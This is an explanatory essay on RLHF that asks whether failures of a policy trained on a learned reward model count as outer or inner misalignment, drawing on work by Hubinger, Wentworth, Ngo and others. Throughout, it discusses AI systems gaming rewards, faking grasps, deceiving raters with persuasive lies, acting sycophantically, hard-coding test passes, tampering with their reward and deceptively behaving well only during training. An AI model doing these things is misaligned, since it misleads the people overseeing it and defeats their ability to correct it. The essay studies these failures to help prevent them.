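# What counts as outer misalignment when training targets a learned proxy for human preference

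## How a learned reward model becomes the training target

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training AI systems on tasks whose goal nobody can write down as a formula. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a number (the reward) after them, and adjusts itself so that actions with high reward become more likely. A video game's score can serve as the reward, but there is no built-in score for how helpful an answer is. In RLHF, developers ask people which of two outputs they prefer, train a neural network (the reward model) to predict those choices, and use its predictions as the reward. The system being trained is the policy, a rule that turns inputs, such as a user's question, into outputs.

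The intended goal is what the designers want the policy to do, whether or not anyone has written it down. The reward model's score is a measurable proxy for that goal. When a policy trained on the proxy misbehaves, researchers commonly ask whether the failure was "outer" (the training objective was wrong) or "inner" (the objective was acceptable, but the system learned something else). When the reward model is itself learned, the details of the training pipeline make this question hard to answer.

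### From comparisons to scores

Christiano, Leike and colleagues introduced the modern form of the method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). Their motivating example was a robot learning to clean a table or scramble an egg. A simple hand-written reward for such a task often produces behaviour that scores well but isn't what the person who wrote the reward wanted. So they showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or a game-playing program. The person picked the better clip, called the two equal, or declined to compare them, which kept the pair out of the database. About an hour of these judgements was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

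OpenAI extended the method to general instruction-following with InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats InstructGPT's training procedure as the canonical recipe. About 40 contractors acted as raters, the people who judge the policy's outputs. They first wrote example answers for the language model GPT-3 to imitate. The team then collected rankings of four to nine answers for each of some 33,000 prompts. The reward model learned from the pairwise comparisons in these rankings, and a ranking of nine answers contains 36 of them.

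To get from choices to scores, both teams relied on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. Let $x$ be a prompt, $a$ and $b$ two answers to it, and $r_\theta(x,a)$ the score that the reward model assigns to $a$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable parameters. The chance that a rater prefers $a$ to $b$ is then

$$P(a \succ b \mid x) = \frac{e^{r_\theta(x,a)}}{e^{r_\theta(x,a)}+e^{r_\theta(x,b)}} = \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,a)-r_\theta(x,b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

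The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess, where the gap between two players' Elo ratings estimates how likely one is to beat the other. Lambert notes in *Reward Modeling* that adding the same constant to every score doesn't change any of the probabilities. Only the gap between scores matters, so a score of 3 means nothing on its own. Ouyang and colleagues had to set the zero point by hand, and chose it so that the example answers written by the raters averaged zero.

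Fitting the reward model means adjusting $\theta$ until the formula assigns high probability to the choices that raters really made. For a pair in which the rater chose $y_w$ and rejected $y_l$, the loss (the quantity that training pushes down) is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w)-r_\theta(x,y_l)\big).$$

The loss for a pair is 0.13 when the reward model scores the chosen answer two points above the rejected one, and 2.13 when it scores the rejected answer two points higher. Training adjusts the scores to reduce this loss.

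The formula assumes that raters' error rate falls towards zero as the difference in quality grows. Christiano and colleagues instead assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted preference at 95% however large the difference. Human judgements are noisy. In the InstructGPT work, two raters agreed on about 73% of comparisons. Reward models predicted a rater's choices roughly as well as another rater would, with an accuracy of about 72% for raters whose judgements they were trained on and about 70% for other raters.

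### From scores to a policy

Once the scores exist, the designers hold $\theta$ fixed and train the policy. Leaving aside refinements, they look for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\,r_\theta(x,y)\;-\;\beta\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

Here $D$ is a collection of prompts, and $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy answers prompt $x$ with $y$. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts and the policy's answers to them. $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the policy's starting point, which for InstructGPT was the model that had learned to imitate the raters' answers. The average of the logarithm is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from that starting point. It is never negative, and it is zero if the policy hasn't changed. The designers choose $\beta$, which sets how heavily moving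 away is penalized. An answer that the trained policy gives ten times as often as the starting model did carries a penalty of $2.3\beta$, so it needs that much extra score to justify the change.

Developers add the penalty because the starting model already has abilities worth keeping and because they don't fully trust the reward model's score. Ouyang and colleagues say they added it "to mitigate overoptimization of the reward model". Overoptimization means training past the point where higher proxy scores come with worse results by the intended goal. They also mixed in some of GPT-3's original next-word training, because the policy was otherwise getting worse at standard language tests. The policy is therefore trained to maximize the reward model's score plus these corrections, which most discussions of outer and inner alignment leave out.

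The procedure worked well by its own measure, rater preference. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of the same-sized GPT-3 model 85% of the time. They even preferred answers from the InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the GPT-3 model with 175 billion.

### What stands beside human comparisons in 2026

Lambert describes RLHF as "now just one piece of post-training", which is all the training that follows a language model's initial training on web text. Developers still use human comparisons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a model released in July, lists "preference selection" among the jobs of the company's paid workers. However, it describes the aim of post-training as behaviour in line with a written constitution, and it gives no figure for how much the comparisons contribute. Some developers train the policy directly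 on the compared pairs, without a separate reward model.

The main new method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer to a mathematics problem or runs the code. The reward does not depend on a rater's opinion, but someone still has to decide what to reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that designers may care about style or length as well as correctness, and that checking correctness does not determine how much each should count. For open-ended tasks, the same paper describes rubrics, which are written criteria that a language model applies one by one, with the results combined into a single reward.

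AI raters can also replace human ones in fitting a reward model. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), several leading models score each response against a rubric, the researchers keep the median score for each criterion, and a smaller reward model learns to reproduce those scores. As with human ratings, the reward model extends judgements about a sample of outputs to outputs that no rater has judged.

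### The chain of objectives

Between what the designers want and what the policy does there are, then, several intermediate stages, and each can depart from the one before it:

1. the intended goal;
2. the raters' judgements, meaning what they approve when they look at an output;
3. the recorded comparisons, a finite database of choices;
4. the reward model's score, which exists for every possible output, including those no rater has seen;
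5. the policy's behaviour.

Rater error is any gap between the intended goal and what raters approve, whether or not the raters were careless. The InstructGPT raters had not written the prompts they judged, and Ouyang and colleagues warn that a rater could read a prompt differently from how its author meant it. Even a rater who followed the training instructions perfectly would have departed somewhat from the intended goal, because those instructions put helpfulness to the user first. For the final evaluation, the team asked raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about".

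Recording loses information as well. A database of choices does not contain the reasons for them, and the reward model must produce one score even when raters disagree. The comparisons also don't cover everything the policy might later write. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons came from models that had not yet been through reinforcement learning, but the reward model then scored a policy that was moving away from those models. A gap between the score and what the raters would have said is reward-model error. Christiano and colleagues encountered this problem early, and report that collecting new comparisons while the policy trained kept it from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward.

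The last step, from score to behaviour, differs from the earlier ones because it takes the score as given and concerns how the policy responds to it. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) built a research programme on this division. The reward model learns what to achieve, while the policy learns how to achieve it, and they see an advantage in being able to examine the alignment of each separately. They explicitly assume that a model can learn users' intentions accurately enough, and they set aside whose preferences should count and how to combine them.

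### The 2019 definitions

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) introduced the terms "outer" and "inner" alignment in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They were concerned that training might produce a network that is itself an optimizer, meaning that it searches through possible plans or outputs for those that score well on some objective represented inside it. They call such a network a mesa-optimizer and its internal objective the mesa-objective. The base objective is the criterion that the training process uses to select among networks. Outer alignment means closing the gap between the base objective and the programmers' intended goal or, in machine-learning terms, "aligning the specified loss function with the intended goal". Inner alignment means closing the gap between the mesa-objective and the base objective.

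The standard example of an outer failure is a boat race. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe training a program to play the game CoastRunners. They wanted it to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the course, and they assumed that the points would reflect progress. The program found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, the program scored on average 20% more than human players. The fault was in the objective, because the program did very well at what it was trained to do.

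The usual example of inner failure comes from CoinRun, a platform game in which an agent dodges obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues gave the agent a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent still cleared the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent trained on correct rewards competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem without changing the reward, which supports the view that the reward was not at fault. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate paper, replicated the failure and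 found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of the level during training was enough for the agent to cope with coins anywhere.

Strictly, the 2019 definition of inner alignment applies only to networks that carry out an internal search. Langosco and colleagues infer their agent's goal from its behaviour, so CoinRun is an inner failure in a slightly looser sense. Still, nobody disputes that it counts as inner, or that the boat counts as outer.

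### Which link is "the objective"?

Both cases are easy to classify because a person wrote the reward rule and anyone can read it. Giving points for hitting targets is the wrong rule for a boat race, while giving ten points for reaching the coin is the right rule for collecting coins. InstructGPT's reward comes from a network whose six billion parameters were learned, not written by a person. Clark and Amodei had suggested human feedback as one remedy for failures like the boat's, but in the same post they worried that a reward extrapolated by a neural network might have "unnatural" regions of high reward that correspond to no sensible goal.

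In a passing remark, Hubinger and colleagues identify the learned reward model of Leike and colleagues with "what we call the base objective". That would make any gap between the intended goal and the reward model's scores a matter of outer alignment. But they also distinguish the base objective from the mesa-objective partly on the ground that programmers specify only the base objective directly. By that test, a reward model's scores look more like a mesa-objective, because the programmers specified a loss for predicting raters' judgments, and training on that loss produced the scores.

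Suppose a policy trained in this way starts padding its answers, since Lambert lists a bias towards length among the known problems of RLHF. If the raters liked long answers, the failure is outer whether the objective is the score or the raters' approval, because rewarding padding already departs from the intended goal. If the reward model was sound but the policy picked up a habit that happened to go with high scores in training, the failure is inner on either reading. A third possibility is that the raters were rewarding thoroughness and the reward model mistook length for it. That failure is outer if the objective is the score. If the objective is to predict the raters, the reward model has failed to learn what it was trained to predict, which sounds like an inner failure, but in the reward model rather than the policy. According to LessWrong's wiki entry on outer alignment, even experienced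 researchers often cannot tell the two kinds of failure apart. Later definitions include one that calls an objective wrong if its best-scoring policy would be bad, but applying that test also requires specifying the objective first.

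## First view: the objective is wrong if its best-scoring policy is bad

Evan Hubinger, who led the 2019 paper, came to think that its definition of outer alignment was too loose because it doesn't specify how closely the loss function must match the intended goal. A designer could require an exact match, up to a change of scale, but Hubinger thought that nearly impossible to achieve. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) instead supposes that training produced a model that was trying to optimise the objective, and asks, "would we like that model?" If the answer is no, the objective is at fault and the failure is outer. Whether training would in fact produce such a model is the problem of inner alignment.

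### Why the test looks at the limit

Let $J(\pi)$ be the score that an objective gives to a policy $\pi$. The best-scoring policies form the set

$$\Pi^*=\{\pi : J(\pi)=\max_{\pi'}J(\pi')\},$$

and the objective is outer aligned if every policy in $\Pi^*$ is at least trying to do what the designers want. The word "trying" excuses honest mistakes. The word "every" makes the test strict. Suppose a reward for tidying a room takes no account of broken vases. A robot that breaks them and a robot that steps around them can then both earn the top score, so the objective fails, even though a perfectly good robot is among its best-scoring policies. One participant in the 2020 discussions thought that no real objective could meet this standard, and would have settled for objectives under which some of the best-scoring policies are good.

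In *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (2020), Hubinger added two idealisations, defining an objective as outer aligned if all models that perform optimally on it "in the limit of perfect training and infinite data" have good intentions. Such a model gets the best possible score on every input, both during training and after deployment.

No such model exists, but the idealisation isolates the effect of the objective. The same objective can produce different behaviour depending on the model's architecture, the examples it happened to see and which of many possible solutions the training algorithm tends to find. In the limit, these factors stop mattering. The model never has to guess about an unfamiliar input and always achieves the best score, so any bad behaviour that remains must come from the objective.

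This view gives the usual verdicts on the two standard examples. Unlimited data for CoinRun would include levels with the coin in every possible place, and an agent that ran past the coin would lose reward. All the best-scoring agents collect the coin, so the reward is not wrong and the failure has another cause. In the boat race, better training only produces a boat that circles the lagoon more efficiently, so the reward is wrong.

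Hubinger gives two reasons for judging objectives in isolation. The first is that objectives outlast the rest of the system. Researchers still train networks to classify images, but they soon abandoned the simple designs they first used. The second is that an objective may look harmless just because the system pursuing it is weak. A reader of the terminology post gave the example of a robot trying to beat its owner at chess. A weak robot looks for good moves, while a strong one might work out how to drug the owner's tea. Hubinger argues that if an objective is sound even at its optimum, a stronger optimiser is much less likely to make the score diverge from the goal.

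Under these definitions, a system needs not only outer alignment but also what Hubinger calls objective robustness (the goal it appears to pursue matches the training objective) and capability robustness (it stays competent in new situations). Inner alignment in the strict 2019 sense is one way of achieving objective robustness. Hubinger also concludes that deception is never an outer alignment failure. A model that behaves well in training so that it can misbehave later must eventually do something that scores badly, so it is not optimal on unlimited data. This reasoning assumes that the objective would give the eventual misbehaviour a low score, which is often in doubt when the reward is learned.

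In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Hubinger returned to a simpler wording, close to the 2019 version. According to a set of notes on Hubinger's *How do we become confident in the safety of a machine learning system?*, he also proposed that year that researchers judge a training method by its "training story", a broader approach than examining the objective alone.

### Applying the test to a reward model

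Hubinger assessed eleven proposals, including the reward-modelling programme of Leike and colleagues. In the version he assessed, people keep giving feedback while the reward model and the agent train together. The agent halts when a situation looks too unfamiliar, and people also inspect the internals of both networks. Hubinger concludes that the method is outer aligned if the feedback ensures that "in the limit, the learned reward model is correct" in all situations the agent judges familiar.

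Hubinger found it very hard to say how outer aligned it would be to train an agent with a reward model learned from human feedback. That depends on how good the feedback is, how reliably the agent can recognise unfamiliar situations, whether the reward model itself turns into an optimiser, and how far the agent can trick people into thinking it has done well. He called the recursive version, in which models trained this way help people judge the next ones, "a very open question".

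Hubinger was more hopeful about imitation than about maximising approval. The best-scoring policy for a model that learns to copy people's answers is known, because it behaves like those people. (The proposal he was assessing uses an imagined tree of people consulting one another, but the same reasoning applies.) When a model learns to maximise approval, the best-scoring policy produces whatever output people would approve of most, and nobody knows what that looks like. Hubinger thought it extremely likely that human approval can be gamed. By this reasoning, the imitation stage of InstructGPT's training should be judged more favourably than the reinforcement learning that followed.

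The phrase "correct in the limit" also implies that the objective here is the whole process that produces the scores, not the scores on a given day. Unlimited feedback would remove errors that come from having too few comparisons, but not errors that raters would keep making however long they were asked. The test is much stricter when applied to the scores of a fixed reward model, such as InstructGPT's. A single undeserved high score that a policy could find is enough to fail it, so probably no learned reward model would pass. Hubinger has also leaned towards this stricter reading. When asked about a model that exploits a security hole to tamper with its own reward, Hubinger called it an outer failure, on the grounds that the ways a loss function can be hacked are part of its specification.

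Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, raised a further problem with the idea of unlimited data. A model receives only finitely many inputs in its lifetime, so it could in principle get a perfect score by memorising the right answers, and a memorised list is hard to describe as having good intentions. Hubinger replied that the requirement covers every input the model is ever given, including in deployment, but conceded that a reward may not be well defined over the whole world, in which case outer alignment "starts breaking down as a concept". A reward model is defined for any text, but its score for text unlike anything the raters judged depends on how the network happens to extrapolate, so it may not reflect their preferences.

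### Wentworth's variant

John Wentworth took the same reasoning to a conclusion that Hubinger rejected. Wentworth (2020), in *"Inner Alignment Failures" Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures*, starts from the usual definition of the best policy in reinforcement learning,

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the average runs over the training environment. Suppose that training yields a policy that behaves badly once deployed. If that policy is optimal by the formula, the training set-up gives its top score to a bad policy, which is an outer failure. If the policy isn't optimal, the optimiser failed to find a better one. Provided the optimiser succeeds, then, every failure to generalise from training to deployment is an outer failure.

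Wentworth illustrates this view with evolution, treated as a training process that selected humans for reproductive success in their ancestral environment. Birth control pills did not exist there, so a willingness to use them did not reduce reproduction, and even a perfectly optimised ancestral human might have had it. Wentworth calls this an outer failure. Masturbation was possible then and presumably wasted a little reproductive effort, so perfect optimisation would have removed it, and Wentworth calls it an inner failure. On this account, inner failures occur only where something exploits a weakness in the optimiser, as when genes bias inheritance in their own favour and spread even though they slightly harm the organism. A model that behaves perfectly in training while waiting to misbehave is an outer failure. CoinRun would also count as an outer failure, contrary to the usual classification,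 because running to the right earned full reward on the training levels.

Ngo objected that no training environment is identical to the world, so nearly every problem that first appears in deployment would count as outer misalignment. Researchers had coined "inner alignment" for a particular kind of generalisation failure, and under the new usage the term would describe almost nothing. Wentworth answered that training does not have to match deployment as long as what the system learns carries over, which methods that learn causal structure aim to achieve.

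Hubinger replied to Wentworth that the average should instead run over all data, including deployment data, and that outer alignment should concern only the objective function. On this definition, a deceptive model must lose score on some of that data, so deception is always an inner alignment failure, the reverse of Wentworth's classification.

Wentworth thought "all data" was too imprecise. When a system maximises an average, the best policy depends on the mixture of data, so the policy that is best when 25% of the data comes from training conditions may not be best when 98% does. Hubinger's side responded that in supervised learning, where each input comes with a correct answer, a perfect score requires being right every time, so the frequencies don't matter. Wentworth pointed out that this holds only if identical inputs always have identical answers. Given enough medical scans, the same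 image will sometimes come from a patient with cancer and sometimes from one without. The system has to choose whichever answer is more common, and that can change between training and deployment.

Wentworth seems to me to have the stronger argument here, and the point matters more for human preferences than for scans. InstructGPT's raters often disagreed with each other. Even with unlimited data from such raters, the best-fitting score would depend on who they were and how often each voted.

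On the disagreement over classification, Wentworth accepted in a note added to the post that Hubinger and Ngo were counting generalisation error as inner misalignment more or less by definition. He called this a reasonable way to divide the subject, though with misleading names. Under this division, the argument is that an outer-aligned objective, full optimisation and no generalisation error are together enough for alignment. Rohin Shah, who also took part, preferred to ask only whether the reward encourages good behaviour on the training inputs, because that is much easier to check.

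### Does human feedback pass the test?

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie has argued on the forum LessWrong that RLHF solves about 80% of outer alignment. The argument is that attempts to write a reward function for a good backflip or accurate summaries fail, while human feedback produces both. Segerie acknowledged that the method does not help with tasks whose right answer people can't recognise, and that policies sometimes game their raters. In one well-known case, a simulated robot hand learned to move in front of a ball so that it appeared to be grasping the ball. Segerie considered this a weak counterexample because anyone who watches the clip carefully can see that the hand isn't holding the ball.

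Charlie Steiner denies that RLHF solves outer alignment at all. In a passage that Segerie's later *Compendium of problems with RLHF* quotes, Steiner argues that training on approval promotes claims that people find convincing and palatable over claims that are true, and that the policy does whatever gets the approve button pressed, "even if that means deceiving you". People make systematic mistakes, which matter more than random ones would, and find certain lies more persuasive than the truth, so a policy that maximises approval will tell those lies. Unlimited feedback would not remove them, since the raters would approve of them again. Steiner thinks deception is worth studying as a separate problem, but sees no reason to keep an objective that rewards it.

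A reader asked Steiner how this could lead to catastrophe, since any half-way reasonable supervision would discourage killing people. Someone replied that it would only discourage getting caught, but the reader was not persuaded. The catastrophic stories seemed to require an AI that seizes control of its reward channel. The reader did not count that as an outer failure because it could happen under any reward, though Hubinger's remark about hackable loss functions implies that it is one. The reader argued that a reward that leaves people alive and in charge has solved the important part of outer alignment, because people can fix the remaining faults as they find them. Steiner wanted more than survival and asked that the AI have an incentive to do the best things.

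The replies to Segerie divide in much the same way. One commenter distinguished policies that look good to an evaluator during training from policies that would be safe to pursue without limit, and concluded that RLHF isn't outer aligned at all. Another counted RLHF as progress because its rewards can "withstand more optimization before producing unintended outcomes" than earlier reward functions could. MIT's *Week 2*, a course session on outer alignment, similarly teaches that better proxies help but don't fully solve the problem. These positions are compatible because the definition allows only a pass or a fail, and a method can become steadily more useful without ever passing.

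Segerie agreed that RLHF breaks under arbitrary optimisation pressure, and replied that this is what the KL penalty is for, though it is difficult to calibrate. The penalty matters to the test because it changes which policy is best. For the training objective given earlier, with score $r_\theta$, starting policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and penalty weight $\beta$, the best-scoring policy has an exact form:

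$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r_\theta(x,y)/\beta}.$$

$Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The best policy is therefore the starting model with its answers reweighted, and an answer the starting model would never give keeps a probability of zero. If the starting model gives two answers equally often and one scores a point higher, the best policy with $\beta=1$ gives the higher-scoring answer about 2.7 times as often as the other. With $\beta=0.1$, it does so about 22,000 times as often. A flawed reward model can pass the test when $\beta$ is large, because the best policy barely differs from a harmless starting model, and fail it when $\beta$ is small. Steiner's argument applies to approval without a penalty. A developer who counts the penalty as part of the objective can avoid its conclusion, but only by giving up some of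 the improvement the reward was meant to bring.

### Can a language model supply the objective?

Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) addressed researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group known for its pessimism about alignment. They had long discussed how hard it would be to specify a function that tells good outcomes from bad ones well enough to be optimised safely. In a 2017 talk, MIRI's Nate Soares illustrated the danger with Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which is told to fill a cauldron and floods the room.

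Barnett argued that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, had brought an adequate function within reach because it could judge whether an outcome is good about as sensibly as an ordinary person. Barnett stressed that people can also see and use these judgments, whereas an AI that merely understood human values might lie about them or say nothing. The claim covered only specifying values, and Barnett did not argue that GPT-4 cares about them or that anyone had solved inner alignment. In the discussion that followed, Barnett said that solving value specification is basically what one needs to build a good reward model. Developers now do something close to this when they have language models grade answers against rubrics.

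Some of the replies did not address Barnett's argument. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, wrote that he had never expected superintelligent machines to have trouble predicting what people would approve of, and that the hard part was getting values into an AI's preferences. Barnett had already said this in the original post. Another reply was that you can also find out what is good by calling a random phone number and asking whoever answers, and nobody thinks that solves part of the alignment problem.

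Soares answered the argument more directly, writing that the hard part of specifying values is "singling out concepts that are robustly worth optimizing for", and that an AI can answer ethical dilemmas as well as a person without doing this. He thought an AI that applied extraordinary optimisation to GPT-4's concept of morality would not produce a good future. Barnett replied that GPT-4 could single out such concepts nearly as well as ordinary people can. Soares agreed, but said that ordinary people can't do it either, at least not directly or in a form suitable for a superintelligent optimiser.

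He also recalled an old argument of Yudkowsky's that is relevant to reward models. Suppose an AI is unsure whether its goal is what people value or what people give a thumbs-up to. It can find out by making something that only looks good. People will rate it highly, and the AI will conclude that its goal is the thumbs-up. Further feedback here makes the learned objective worse, which is a serious problem for a test that relies on unlimited data.

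Other participants described how optimizing for a reward model that generally judges well could still lead to bad behavior. Daniel Kokotajlo imagined an agent that reads a paper containing harmful text that the reward model scores very highly. If the agent's goal is a high score from a normally working reward model, it will produce that text, even after training has ended. A later commenter noted that language models trained on human feedback still have such adversarial examples, inputs crafted to make them fail, and expected this to continue. David Krueger added that small differences between an AI's values and people's may be harmless in a chatbot but dangerous in a robot, which has many more ways to exploit them.

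Barnett accepted much of this about superintelligence, granting that there might be "weird bugs" when a human-level specification of values is "optimized to the extreme". This view tests objectives under extreme optimisation, so the concession is decisive by its standard. Barnett's remaining claim is about current systems. He restated it a year later, saying that people around 2015 feared machines that would carry out flawed instructions to the letter, whereas language models usually do what the user meant. That is good evidence that a learned objective can be serviceable under moderate optimisation. Soares and Barnett disagree mainly about whether the worry was ever about moderate optimisation.

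### No training run reaches the optimum

The main difficulty with this view is that real training stops well short of the best possible score. Hubinger acknowledged from the start that practical systems never reach a perfect score, and that a partly trained model can be bad even if the best-scoring policy is good. Such a model may have learned a goal that merely resembles the objective, or it may be faking good behaviour. CoinRun's objective, for example, passes this view's test but still produced a bad model.

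A developer also learns little from knowing that an objective fails the test. If Steiner is right, the approval of InstructGPT's raters was never a sound objective, yet training on it for a while produced a model that those raters much preferred. A developer needs to know how much a reward can be optimised before its score diverges from the intended goal. Researchers have measured this in experiments, but it is a matter of degree, and the definition only sorts objectives into right and wrong.

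Alex Turner objects to the whole strategy behind the view. According to CHAI's *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard Problems* (2023), he argues that capturing what people want very accurately in a loss function, and then getting an AI to care only about that function, adds unnecessary difficulties and assumptions.

The limit also makes the test awkward to apply to failures that have already happened. Suppose again that a chatbot has begun to pad its answers. An investigator can call the failure outer on this view only by knowing whether the best-scoring policy would pad them too. That is easy to work out from the boat race's scoring rule, but nobody can work out the best policy from a learned reward model, and the chatbot is not an example of that policy. The investigator does have the answers the chatbot gave during training and the scores they received.

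## Second view: the failure is outer if training rewarded bad behaviour

With those records, an investigator can look for padded answers that scored well. If the reward model gave padding high scores during training, the failure is outer on the second view, because the chatbot learned what training rewarded. If the scores were sound throughout and the chatbot began padding only on questions unlike those in training, it generalized badly from good feedback, and the failure is inner. Only rewards given during training count towards this classification.

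The 2022 paper *Goal Misgeneralization* draws roughly this distinction, linking outer misalignment to "specification gaming", where the feedback is incorrect, and inner misalignment to goal misgeneralization, where the feedback is correct but fits more than one goal. DeepMind (2020) illustrated specification gaming with a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm flipped the red block over. This failure is outer because training rewarded the flip, whereas training never rewarded the CoinRun agent for running past a coin, so its failure is inner.

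### Why only past rewards should count

The best argument for this view comes from the way training works. In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, each update changes the policy's adjustable parameters $\phi$ by

$$\Delta\phi=\eta\sum_i r(x_i,y_i)\,\nabla_\phi\log\pi_\phi(y_i\mid x_i),$$

where $y_i$ is the answer the policy actually gave to prompt $x_i$, $r$ is its reward and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The gradient $\nabla_\phi$ is the direction that makes the answer more likely, so highly rewarded answers get the largest push. Answers that the policy never gave don't appear in the sum.

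Two reward functions can agree on every answer that came up in training but disagree about a disaster that never did. With the same starting point and random choices, training on either one follows the same steps and produces the same policy. If that policy later causes the disaster, a test based on the whole reward function could classify the failure as outer under one reward function and inner under the other. Hubinger's test can do this because it depends on the best policy over all possible inputs.

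The second argument is that the two kinds of failure have different remedies. Developers can address an outer failure by correcting the feedback, and an inner failure by changing the situations the model trains in. Correcting the reward on inputs that never come up in training doesn't change the trained model.

*Goal Misgeneralization* illustrates the second remedy with a small grid game. The agent gains a point for each apple and loses one when a monster hits it. Shields protect it but earn nothing. Agents trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters are nearly always present, kept collecting shields in longer games after the monsters were gone. Agents trained with the same rewards on 100-step episodes didn't have this problem, because their training included time without monsters. By contrast, more training would only have made the robot arm better at flipping blocks.

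Causes and remedies don't always match, however. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* describes a way to reduce outer failures without changing the faulty reward. The method generates answers with prompts that discourage misbehaviour, then trains the model as if it had been answering prompts that permit it. Any loophole the model exploits then looks like compliance with the prompt, so the model is less likely to learn it as a general habit. The method reduced sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and the writing of special-purpose code to pass incorrect tests. A remedy can work without addressing the cause, so these results don't show that the rewards were sound, and developers can't infer the cause of a failure from the remedy that worked.

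The usual fixes don't always work on inner failures either. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with a model of its surroundings. Improving that model normally helps the agent cope with new situations, but if the agent has the wrong goal, it will also plan more competently towards that goal.

It can also be hard to find out what training rewarded. When asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, InstructGPT gave detailed advice. *Goal Misgeneralization* suggests that the model was trained mostly on harmless questions, where being informative was always right, and then answered harmful ones the same way, which would make the failure inner. But the raters' instructions during training put helpfulness first, so the raters may have preferred such answers, which would make the failure outer. One of InstructGPT's creators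 guessed that the raters had disagreed and that rewards for these answers were noisy, but the case remains unresolved.

### Ngo's tests

Richard Ngo worked towards this view through a series of definitions in his 2022 post *Outer vs inner misalignment*.

To apply the first definition, we put a trained policy in a new environment without further training and score its behaviour there by the original reward function. If the policy behaves incompetently, its abilities have failed to generalize, and the failure is neither outer nor inner. If it does something competent but undesirable, a high score makes the failure outer and a low score makes it inner. By this definition the CoinRun failure is inner, which is the usual verdict.

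This test still relies on a reward that nobody gave. Ngo noted that when the new environment is very different from the old one, there may be several reasonable ways to extend the reward function to it, even if the rewards come from human evaluators.

Ngo's next definition therefore classifies misbehaviour by its cause. The policy isn't learning in the new environment, so how anyone would score its behaviour there can't be a cause. That leaves the rewards it received in training and its inductive biases, meaning a learning system's tendency to settle on some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. The failure is outer if incorrect rewards were mainly responsible, and inner if inductive biases were.

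The training rewards and the policy's own inclinations both contribute to everything it does, so Ngo suggests measuring how much the rewards would have had to change to prevent the misbehaviour. The failure is clearly outer if correcting a few rewards would have been enough, and clearly inner if the policy was so strongly inclined to misbehave that changing the rewards would hardly have helped.

The third definition applies the same idea to goals. Ngo defines a goal as a feature of possible outcomes, represented inside the network, that closely tracks how highly the policy values those outcomes. A misaligned goal is an outer failure to the extent that different training rewards could have prevented it. Designers can sometimes improve on rewards that contained no mistakes, so this test differs slightly from asking whether the rewards were incorrect. Ngo expects prevention to be difficult in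 very capable systems, partly because a policy with almost any goal could earn high rewards by acting deceptively.

Ngo also sketches a more speculative version for systems that keep learning after release. In this version, a failure is outer if better feedback at that stage could have changed the system's goals in time. The difference between a goal that takes ten updates to change and one that takes 100,000 is a matter of degree, and Ngo does not think the concept needs an exact boundary.

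### Reward tampering

A policy tampers with its reward when it interferes with whatever produces the reward, for instance by hacking the computer that calculates it. Ngo's first test is ambiguous here, because the policy receives a high reward, which suggests an outer failure, but the original function would have scored the behaviour very low without the tampering, which suggests an inner one. Asking about causes doesn't settle the matter either. If designers run a sensible reward function on hardware that is easy to hack, and the agent learns the goal of hacking it, Ngo finds that neither label "seems quite right" and puts tampering in a third category.

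Ngo doesn't expect tampering to be a major reason why policies acquire bad goals, because it is a complex strategy that an agent would be unlikely to attempt unless it was already misaligned. Manipulating human supervisors during training is a possible exception, but Ngo thinks this is similar enough to other misbehaviour that the usual two categories cover it in most cases.

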